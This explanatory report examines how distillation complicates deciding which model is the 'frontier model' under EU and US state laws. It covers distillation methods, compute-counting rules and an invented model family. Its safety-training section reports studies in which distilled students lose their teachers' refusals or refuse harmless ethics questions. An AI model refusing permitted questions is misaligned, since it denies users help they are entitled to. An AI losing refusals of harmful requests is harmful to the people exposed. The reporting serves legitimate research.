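# Which model counts as the frontier model when distilled versions are released after their teachers

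## Teachers, students and the duties attached to frontier models

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that ranks among the most capable of its time. The European Union and three US states have passed laws placing special duties on companies that build such models. The companies must test the models for dangerous abilities, publish some of what they find, report serious accidents and protect the models from theft. Many developers have also written their own, similar safety rules. Applying these laws and rules requires identifying which model is the frontier model. That is easy enough when a company's newest model is also its largest and its best.

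Distillation makes it harder to identify the frontier model, because the newest model may not be the largest, the original or the most capable. A developer who distills trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student takes on much of the teacher's ability at a smaller size. A company can spend heavily on a large model, distill a smaller one from it and put the smaller one on sale months later. The student is then the newest model, but the teacher is still the largest and the original. Which of them is more capable may depend on the task, because the developer can keep training the student after distillation until it surpasses its teacher at some kinds of work.

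Products already on the market come close to this. In December 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Flash, the fast and cheap member of its family, a month after Gemini 3 Pro. 9to5Google (2025) reported that Flash was comparable to Pro and beat it in some areas, including MMMU Pro, a test of reasoning about images and text together. In *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you*, Google put Flash ahead of Pro at agentic coding, meaning programming that a model carries out over many steps, with a score of 78% on the SWE-bench Verified test. Whether or not Google distilled Flash from Pro, which of the two was its best model that month depended on the task.

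Everyday definitions do not settle which model counts as the frontier model. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes frontier models in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) as the most capable models "available at a given time", which leaves open whether a model that never leaves its developer's servers counts as available. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) listed seven frontier models as of May 2026, one from each of seven companies. Such a list is fine for a briefing, but a legal duty needs a more precise definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a class of products without some way to tell whether a given product belongs to it, and that companies left guessing will either do too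 much or do too little and risk punishment. The European Commission acknowledges this difficulty in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which say that techniques such as distillation make it "difficult to clearly delineate a model and its lifecycle".

### How developers make a model

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called parameters, which are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most parameters are weights, which determine how strongly one node of the model's network influences another, but people in the field often call the whole list "the weights". Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computer chips can run the model, so stealing the weights amounts to stealing the model. Some large models have a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the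 parameters on any given input. Developers call the parameters in use "active parameters" to distinguish them from the total.

Models process and produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The number of tokens in the training material measures how much text the model was trained on.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one calculation on a number with a decimal point. Compute typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, as the European Commission notes, so it is a convenient single measure of the scale of training. A model with a tenth of the parameters takes about a tenth as much compute to train on the same text.

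Training happens in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs a very large amount of text, images or audio through the model to give it a broad base of knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) states that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, the developer trains the model further on a narrower set of examples to adapt it to a task or make it more useful in general. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts its weights using rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Developers can repeat the later stages on a model that is already on sale and release the result as a new version.

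Distillation can be used at several of these points. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a large model needs powerful hardware and a lot of electricity every time someone uses it, whereas developers often want a model that performs as well with fewer resources, perhaps on a laptop or a phone. The student also needs much less training than its teacher did. The USCC adds that a student usually remains less powerful than its teacher "if left as is", but a developer can modify it further. Any model that a developer derives from another of its own, whether by distilling it, compressing it, training it further or fitting it with different safeguards, is a variant of the earlier one.

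### What the duties are and who imposes them

The EU's AI Act has the widest set of duties. They apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a class meant for the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Only the Commission enforces these rules, through its AI Office, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and reserves the heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, with annual revenues above $500 million. New York and Illinois now have statutes with the same compute threshold, and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would add it to federal law, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal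 Definition Should Too*.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act first requires a provider to evaluate its model's capabilities with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks it finds. California's law concerns catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Large developers must set out how they judge whether a model's abilities could pose such a risk.

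California also requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, available to outsiders. For smaller frontier developers, the report mostly describes the model, covering its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. Developers may include all this in a system card, the report on abilities, tests and safeguards that many already publish.

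In Europe the company must also notify the regulator. The European Commission's *Article 52* text, consolidated to July 2026, gives a provider two weeks from when its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or from when it becomes known that the model will. The two weeks can start before training ends, since developers plan their compute in advance. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and it must keep a public list of models with systemic risk. Keeping that list requires deciding what counts as a separate model.

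The European rule requires incidents to be reported "without undue delay". A Californian developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state encourages, but does not require, reports about models that don't meet its definition of a frontier model. Whether an accident must be reported can therefore depend on how the law classifies the model involved.

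Security duties apply even to models that no customer has used. European providers must protect the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it. Large Californian developers must describe how they keep outsiders and their own staff from tampering with unreleased weights or moving them elsewhere. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their frontier models in-house.

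Developers' own frameworks overlap with these duties. Companies use them to commit to particular safeguards once their models reach particular levels of ability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

Other bodies rank models without imposing duties on their developers. LMArena scores models by the votes of users who compare their answers, and Artificial Analysis runs its own measurements of quality, speed and price. Google drew on both in its launch announcement *Gemini 3 Flash*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests models, and Sexton describes its closer work with developers as voluntary. A model can top all of these rankings without its developer having to file a new report.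 The results may still matter as evidence, because the European Commission takes benchmark scores into account when a company disputes its model's place in the European class.

### An invented family of three models

Teacher, Student and Update are fictional models made by a fictional company. Their figures are round numbers, but nothing about the model family is unusual.

Teacher, the large model, has 1 trillion active parameters. The company trained it on 50 trillion tokens and finished in January. The company has never sold Teacher and uses it only in-house.

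Student has 100 billion parameters, a tenth of Teacher's active count. The company trained it on 15 trillion tokens, of which Teacher generated 2 trillion, and has sold it since May. Its test scores are slightly below Teacher's.

Update, on sale since October, is Student after a further 4 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The extra training added no parameters. Update now beats Teacher at coding but still trails it in biology. Real developers also build new models from earlier ones. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), for example, lists Gemini 3.6 Flash under "Model dependencies" as the model it is based on.

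| Ordering | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest | Update (October) | Student (May) | Teacher (January) |
| Largest | Teacher (1 trillion active parameters) | Student and Update, level (100 billion) | |
| Most capable at coding | Update | Teacher | Student |
| Most capable in biology | Teacher | Student and Update, both behind | |
| Original | Teacher | Student | Update |

Some of these rows depend on choices about what to count and how to measure it. Teacher's date is when it was completed, while the dates for Student and Update are when they went on sale. Someone who counts only products on the market would drop Teacher and treat Student as the original. Capability has two rows because an average over coding and biology could put either Teacher or Update first, depending on how much weight each subject gets.

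Different duties also concern different models in the family. If a customer's system causes an accident in November, the model involved is probably Update or Student. A thief who wants help with a biological weapon would gain most from stealing Teacher, which no customer has ever used. A safety report from May describes Student before it had Update's coding skill, and its tests may never have been run on Teacher.

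Legislators, regulators and developers have eight kinds of test to choose from in deciding which of the three owes what:

- training compute, with the question of whether Teacher's share counts toward Student's;
- descent, so that a model takes on duties because of the model it came from;
- measured capability, against fixed levels or against the best rival models;
- the developer's own framework, and what it provides for variants;
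- the name or version number under which the company sells the model;
- the date of release, or of first use inside the company;
- proof of identity, meaning evidence that the model on sale is the one that the company tested and reported on;
- the size of the developer, which attaches duties to the company and not to any single model.

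## How distillation passes ability to a smaller model

How Student compares with Teacher depends partly on the distillation method. A student can learn from its teacher's probabilities, from text the teacher wrote, or from the teacher's corrections to the student's own work. With any of these methods, the student differs from the teacher in more than size. In published experiments, students can learn mathematics and programming very well from their teachers, but they learn broad factual knowledge less well and may not pick up the teacher's safety training at all.

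### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the developer adjusts the weights to make the token that comes next in a real text more probable, and all other tokens count as equally wrong.

A trained model's probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone, because they also show which wrong answers are nearly right. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues used this information by training a small model to match a large model's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. Before comparing the two models, they divided the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, so unlikely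 answers have more influence on the small model.

Training works by reducing a quantity called the loss. For each token, the distillation loss is:

> loss = (1 − λ) × [−log q(correct token)] + λ × τ² × KL(p_τ ‖ q_τ)
>
> KL(p_τ ‖ q_τ) = the sum, over every token a, of p_τ(a) × log [p_τ(a) / q_τ(a)]

Here q is the student's probability, τ is the temperature, and p_τ and q_τ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at that temperature. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows when the student's probability is low where the teacher's is high. The developer chooses λ, the share of the loss that comes from the teacher. Raising the temperature weakens the teacher's signal by roughly 1/τ², and the factor τ² restores it. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani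 and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss, apart from a small stabilizing term and a constant that does not affect training.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The table compares two possible versions of a student with their teacher, using natural logarithms.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Paris | Ordinary loss | KL at τ = 1 | τ² × KL at τ = 2 |
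|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | | | |
| Teacher at τ = 2 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.15 | | | |
| Student, version A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Student, version B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Both versions give the right answer a probability of 0.60, so ordinary training penalizes them equally. But version B gives Paris a higher probability than Sydney, which is a worse mistake, and the KL term penalizes it about twice as much as version A. At a temperature of 2, the penalty is three times as large. But Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at a temperature of 1, so higher temperatures are not always better.

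Matching probabilities in this way requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a shared vocabulary between the two models. A company distilling its own model can easily meet both requirements.

### Training on the teacher's text

A simpler method is to train the student on answers written by the teacher, as if they were ordinary text. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that this needs no access to the teacher's probabilities. It therefore also works when the teacher is a rival's model that the developer can reach only through a paid service. The invented company used this method for Student.

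The text can include the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before their final answers, and a student trained on these reasoning traces can learn the procedure as well as the result. The best-known early case is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, DeepSeek fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on R1's traces. Alibaba made the Qwen models and Meta made the Llama models, so each student learned from DeepSeek's model but started with another company's weights.

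In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured how much traces add. They trained a student model with 3 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B, on the outputs of three commercial models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview). They tested it on grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

| Training of the 3-billion-parameter student | GSM8K | MATH |
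|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Traces from Claude | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On GSM8K, almost all of the gain came from the traces. On MATH, training on questions and answers alone raised the score to 11%, and adding traces raised it by another one to five points. Some of the rise from about 1% may also reflect the student learning the expected answer format, which a base model often doesn't follow before this training.

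In the main experiment, Allouah and colleagues used one of the R1 students, a 7-billion-parameter model, as the teacher. It scored 87% on GSM8K and 62% on MATH. The Llama student trained on its output reached about 57% and 15%, or roughly two thirds of the teacher's score on the easier test and a quarter on the harder one. Each training run used only about 5,000 problems and traces of roughly a thousand tokens at most, so the results don't show the most that a student of this size can learn.

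### Correcting the student's own attempts

A student that learns only from its teacher's writing never practices recovering from its own mistakes. In use, it has to continue from whatever it has already written, including errors its teacher would not have made. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning research showing that, in the worst case, the total effect of small errors grows with the square of the task's length.

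On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write first. Suppose the student is solving an equation and makes a sign error in the third line. The training procedure runs the teacher over the student's text and records the probability the teacher assigns to each token. If that probability is higher than the student's, the update makes the token more likely, and if it is lower, less likely. The update therefore penalizes the sign error where it occurred. The teacher also guides the fourth line given the mistake in the third, which a correct worked solution could not do. That guidance can be poor, because the teacher may also make mistakes when it continues from text that contains an error.

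In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model often gets a single score for a whole attempt. Learning from feedback on every token takes less compute. Alibaba used both kinds of distillation on six smaller models, according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It first trained them on text from larger Qwen3 models, then had them write their own answers and trained them to match the logits of a teacher with 32 billion or 235 billion parameters. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* reports that this approach took about a tenth of the chip-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

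Developers have since also used distillation to combine the skills of several specialized models in one. Training a single model by reinforcement learning in many subjects is difficult because skills gained in one stage tend to fade in the next. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek therefore trained a separate expert for each domain and distilled them all into a single model. NVIDIA used more than ten specialized teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* notes that the teachers in such recipes are usually the same size as the student and started from the same base model. For GLM-5, the teacher was an earlier checkpoint of the same model. So a teacher may be neither larger nor more capable overall than its student, and it may never have been a separate product.

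### Where the student's weights come from

A developer can start a student model from random weights, in which case everything it learns comes from its training text and the teacher's signals. The developer can also start from an existing small model that has already been trained on a broad range of text, as DeepSeek did with Qwen and Llama.

A third possibility is to make the student by pruning a copy of the teacher, which means removing parts of the network, such as whole layers or the nodes that contribute least. Pruning damages the copy, so the developer then repairs it by distilling from the intact teacher. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) describes this as a common approach.

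A pruned student contains weights set during its teacher's training run, while a student built from fresh weights contains none of them, even if it imitates the teacher closely. Comparing that second student's weights with the teacher's would not reveal the connection.

### How much ability passes, and at what cost

Busbridge and colleagues tried to predict a student's quality before training it. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and measured how well each predicted unseen English web text. Their distillation scaling law has this general form, where a lower loss means a better model:

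> student's loss = teacher's loss + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student and D is the number of tokens in its distillation training. The constants A, B, α, β and γ come from the experiments. The factor g depends on the teacher's loss and on how that loss compares with the loss the student would reach without a teacher. As the student gets bigger and trains for longer, the second term shrinks and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The law fitted the results to within about 1%. It implies that the teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss, so a small, thoroughly trained teacher works as well as a large one with the same loss.

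The factor g also captures the capacity gap: improving the teacher helps the student up to a point and then makes it worse, because the student can no longer model what the teacher does. *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems. The smallest student, with half a billion parameters, reached 40.8% under a 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% under a 7-billion one and 37.7% under a 14-billion one. The differences are small and each figure comes from one run, but *KDFP* (2026), which tested a different method on a different family of models, also found that moving from a 2.8-billion-parameter teacher to a 6.9-billion one largely failed to help.

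Busbridge and colleagues divide the cost of distillation into three parts. With the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for each token a model reads or writes, and six for each token it trains on, the parts look like this for the invented family:

- training Student: 6 × 100 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 9 × 10^24 FLOP
- running Teacher to write text for Student: 2 × 1 trillion parameters × 2 trillion tokens = 4 × 10^24 FLOP
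- training Teacher in the first place: 6 × 1 trillion parameters × 50 trillion tokens = 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Student's own training thus took 3% as much compute as Teacher's. How much of the remaining compute counts toward Student is a legal question, but the answer also determines whether distillation saves compute. Busbridge and colleagues found that a company that has no teacher and wants only one small model should train it directly, because distillation always gave a worse student for the same total compute when the teacher's training was counted. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or will have other uses, and when the student's training compute is below a limit that rises with the student's size. Above that limit, ordinary training is as good or better.

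Estimates of how much compute distillation saves depend on what is being compared. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that a developer can match a teacher with up to about ten times less compute. They base this mostly on students that were up to ten times smaller than their teachers, such as TinyBERT, which was 7.5 times smaller than Google's BERT. A model ten times smaller needs ten times less compute only if it trains on the same number of tokens. Pistillo and Villalobos also show a comparison of distilled models with similar models trained without a teacher. The best distilled models reached the same performance with 60% less compute, or 2.5 times less. All their examples are from before 2025.

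### Students that surpass their teachers

A student can also end up better than its teacher, most simply by being larger. Bao and colleagues tested 25 pairs of models, and in every pair with a teacher smaller than the student, the student's best score was higher than the teacher's. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 77.7% after learning from the smallest teacher and 87.3% after learning from one its own size. In the law they fitted, the student's remaining error is nearly proportional to the teacher's error and falls as the student grows. The student gains skill at a task from the teacher and adds knowledge and reasoning strategies that the teacher lacks.

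Smaller students sometimes surpass their teachers, though less often. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion parameters surpassed its 8-billion-parameter teacher at Knights & Knaves, logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The teacher solved 64.5% of the puzzles at the first attempt. The result covers a single narrow task, and it depended on the training method. Under standard on-policy distillation, the same student's score collapsed partway through training, then recovered but stayed below the teacher's.

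More often the developer simply keeps going after distillation. That is how Update overtook Teacher at coding, and a real model from June 2026 shows how far the approach can go. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo. They started from one of Alibaba's small coding models and trained it on several worked solutions to each problem, written by stronger teachers that they do not name. They then applied reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and science, and distilled the best results of those stages back into one model. Here are its scores beside those of four much larger models:

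| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 93.3 | 85.0 | 87.6 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 95.8 | 85.5 | 86.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 91.3 | 83.6 | 88.4 |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 80.2 | 70.2 |

VibeThinker-3B, the smallest model in the table, comes second in mathematics, ahead of a model more than three hundred times its size. In coding it is within a point of DeepSeek V3.2. In science it comes last by 12 points, and the second-smallest model comes first. Ranking the models by size, mathematics, coding or science gives four different orders. VibeThinker-3B would also rank at or near the bottom by training compute, since Xu and colleagues say the flagship models they compare it with had substantially larger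 training budgets.

The comparison has weaknesses. The AIME 2026 benchmark combines two 15-question exams, so a difference of a tenth of a point means nothing. Raschka also notes in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* that the rival scores come from separate reports and leaderboards, not one shared test setup, and that the developer has not disclosed its total computing time. The developer did not test each stage of training separately, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from distillation. Still, VibeThinker-3B's results contrast sharply with those of the Llama student in *The Distillation Game*, which scored no more than about 16% on MATH. Both models have 3 billion parameters, so size alone cannot explain the Llama student's low score.

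### Knowledge that passes less well

Xu and colleagues propose the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis to explain the science result. Solving a mathematics problem takes search, error-checking and the combination of many steps, and they think a small network can hold a compact set of such procedures. Factual knowledge needs more room because there are a great many facts and each one takes up space. The hypothesis fits their scores, but one model is weak evidence, and the training concentrated on problems with checkable answers. A developer who put as much effort into teaching facts might narrow the gap.

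Song and Zheng cite earlier research in which student models closely copied the style of their teachers' answers but remained less competent. Such a student may impress a user in conversation but do much worse on a test of knowledge.

There is little direct evidence on whether distillation passes on dangerous knowledge as well as it passes on general ability, which matters a great deal for frontier rules. Allouah and colleagues warn that distillation can speed the spread of safety-relevant capabilities, but they tested only mathematics. Bao and colleagues also tested mathematics, and Busbridge and colleagues measured text prediction. The closest evidence comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. If help with a biological weapon depends on remembering many obscure facts about pathogens and laboratory methods, VibeThinker's 12-point gap suggests that a much smaller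 student would be less useful than a large model.

Hacking may be different. Much of it resembles programming, and a developer can check automatically whether an attack on a test system worked, so it suits the kind of training that brought VibeThinker close to its larger rivals. But Raschka notes that VibeThinker's developers did not train it to use tools or to program over many steps, and real attacks need both. These are inferences from related subjects, so a developer has to test Student to find out what it can do in biology or hacking.

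### Safety training

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a student model may not learn to refuse them from its teacher during distillation, or it may become less likely to refuse requests that it refused before.

In *DART* (2026), a project on when a model should treat demographic groups differently, the student learned to reason about the question, but the teacher's safety properties did not carry over automatically. This is possibly because the examples showed the teacher's reasoning explicitly but left its limits implicit. Teaching the limits explicitly helps only partly. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studied students that learned from their teachers to reason about safety before answering. They still fell short of their teachers, and the gap was not strictly proportional to the teacher's capability. Some unsafe answers came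 from behavior of the base model that remained after the new training.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measured the second problem in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took small models that already refused harmful requests and distilled larger models into them using only harmless instructions. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B complied 12% of the time before distillation and 40% after. Google's Gemma-2-2B went from 16% to 51% on a similar test.

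Those figures come from runs that used each model's chat template, the hidden markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Without the markers, Llama's rate rose only to 30% and Gemma's to 19%. With the markers used for just one of the two models, Llama's rate on HarmBench hardly changed. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data with the template also raised that rate, to 23%, so distillation is not the only kind of training with this effect.

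Distillation can make a model safer in some ways and less safe in others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained ones. The distilled models leaked private information less often (50% of the time against 97% in one attack setting). But they agreed with stereotypes about twice as often on harmless prompts, and they refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models. A single safety score would hide these differences. Teacher's refusal tests from January are therefore poor evidence about Student in May. Student's own results may no longer hold for Update in October, because even harmless further training can weaken refusals.

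## Counting the training compute of a distilled model

Student's own training took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% of what Teacher's took. That is below the thresholds that European and American lawmakers have set for frontier models. But Student's training also relied on compute used for Teacher, and the more of that compute a regulator adds to Student's total, the more thresholds Student crosses. If the regulator adds all of it, Student's total is slightly higher than Teacher's.

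### The thresholds and their legal status

The EU has the lowest threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The rule has applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission also uses a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, as a sign that a language model is general-purpose, and Student's training compute is 90 times that.

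California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's definition of a frontier model, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, covers foundation models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Because the definition includes integer operations, a developer can't do some of the arithmetic in whole numbers and leave it out of the count. The Commission also counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

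New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition, as given by IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher, follows California's almost word for word. Maldonado notes that the amendment removed the original act's $100 million floor on compute costs and its clause on distilled models.

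Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same definition. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

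Congress has not enacted a federal threshold. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed one of 10^26 in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). On 23 July, the two representatives introduced a bill developed from it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

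The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on Trahan's website misprints the threshold as 10 × 26, or 260 operations, which would cover every foundation model ever trained. The sponsors plainly mean 10^26, the figure in their June draft.

### What the European Commission counts

Of these lawmakers and regulators, the European Commission has given the most detailed account of how to add up the compute. An annex to its July 2025 guidelines gives providers two ways to make the estimate. The first works from the model's design:

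> C ≈ 6 × P × D

A model's training compute in FLOP, C, is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so a teacher with P parameters uses about 2 × P × D FLOP to generate D tokens.

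The Commission offers this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, counting all parameters instead of only the active ones would overstate the compute.

The second method works from the hardware:

> C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of peak speed the chips achieved. Suppose the invented company trained Student for 42 days on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for which the Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At half of peak speed, the run comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as the first method gives. At 40% of peak speed, it comes to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

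Because such inputs are uncertain, the Commission accepts any estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure reported. Providers must document their assumptions. They should first estimate compute before the main pre-training run starts, then track it throughout the model's development.

The formulas give the cost of a single activity, and the provider still has to decide which activities to add together. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It then gives examples on both sides:

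| Compute | Treatment under the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|
| Training the model itself, at every stage | Counts |
| Running a model to write training text that stays private | Counts, including text the developer discards |
| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts it from | Counts |
| Running a model to write training text that is publicly accessible | Need not count |
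| Training the parent model used in distillation | Need not count |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | Need not count |
| Evaluations, and research that helps only through lessons its staff learn | Need not count |

For example, under the rule on discarded text, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have picked the best 10 without generating the rest.

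For a distilled model, the Commission counts the compute used to generate text with the teacher but not the compute used to train the teacher. The law firm DLA Piper, however, states in its summary of the guidelines that the compute count for distilled and quantized versions of a model must take into account the FLOP used to create the original. (Quantizing a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it takes up less memory.) The text that the Commission approved on 18 July 2025 contradicts this for distillation, since it expressly exempts compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation".

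DLA Piper's reading is more defensible for quantized models, because they keep the original's weights. But the firm was writing about the 10^23 threshold, where the Commission's definition is even narrower and covers only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's own parameters. If the invented company applied DLA Piper's reading to the 10^25 threshold, it would overstate Student's total more than twentyfold.

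The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A court might find the exemption for parent models hard to reconcile with the general rule, since Teacher's training contributed to what Student can do. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that follows them takes little risk for now. The Commission also warns that the list of exemptions may change as technology evolves.

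### Four totals for Student

The table shows how much the choice of what to include matters. Update's figures add the 4 × 10^24 FLOP of its later training.

| What the total includes | Student | Update |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | 9 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Own training, plus running Teacher to write 2 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| The same, if the company kept only one Teacher token in ten | 4.9 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^25 |
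| Own training, plus running Teacher for 2 trillion tokens and training it | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.2 × 10^26 |

The Commission's method gives the second row, or the third if the company discarded most of the text Teacher generated. In the third row, Teacher generated 20 trillion tokens and the company kept 2 trillion. Generating them took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times as much as training Student. Careful filtering usually produces better training text, so the filtering that raises the count here also improves the student.

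Student is over the European threshold in both rows, but in the second row it is over by only 30%, and the company has several ways to get back under. One is to use the error margin, which allows a reported figure of 1.0 × 10^25 if the true figure is no more than 30% higher. Student's true figure is exactly 30% higher. The presumption applies only to models above 10^25, so a company that reported 1.0 × 10^25 would not have to notify anyone. But the margin applies to honest estimates, and this company has no good reason to report the lower number because it knows how many parameters and tokens it used. A company that had kept poor records of Teacher's discarded text might have a good reason to. In the third row the margin makes no difference, because even the lowest acceptable estimate is about 3.8 × 10^25.

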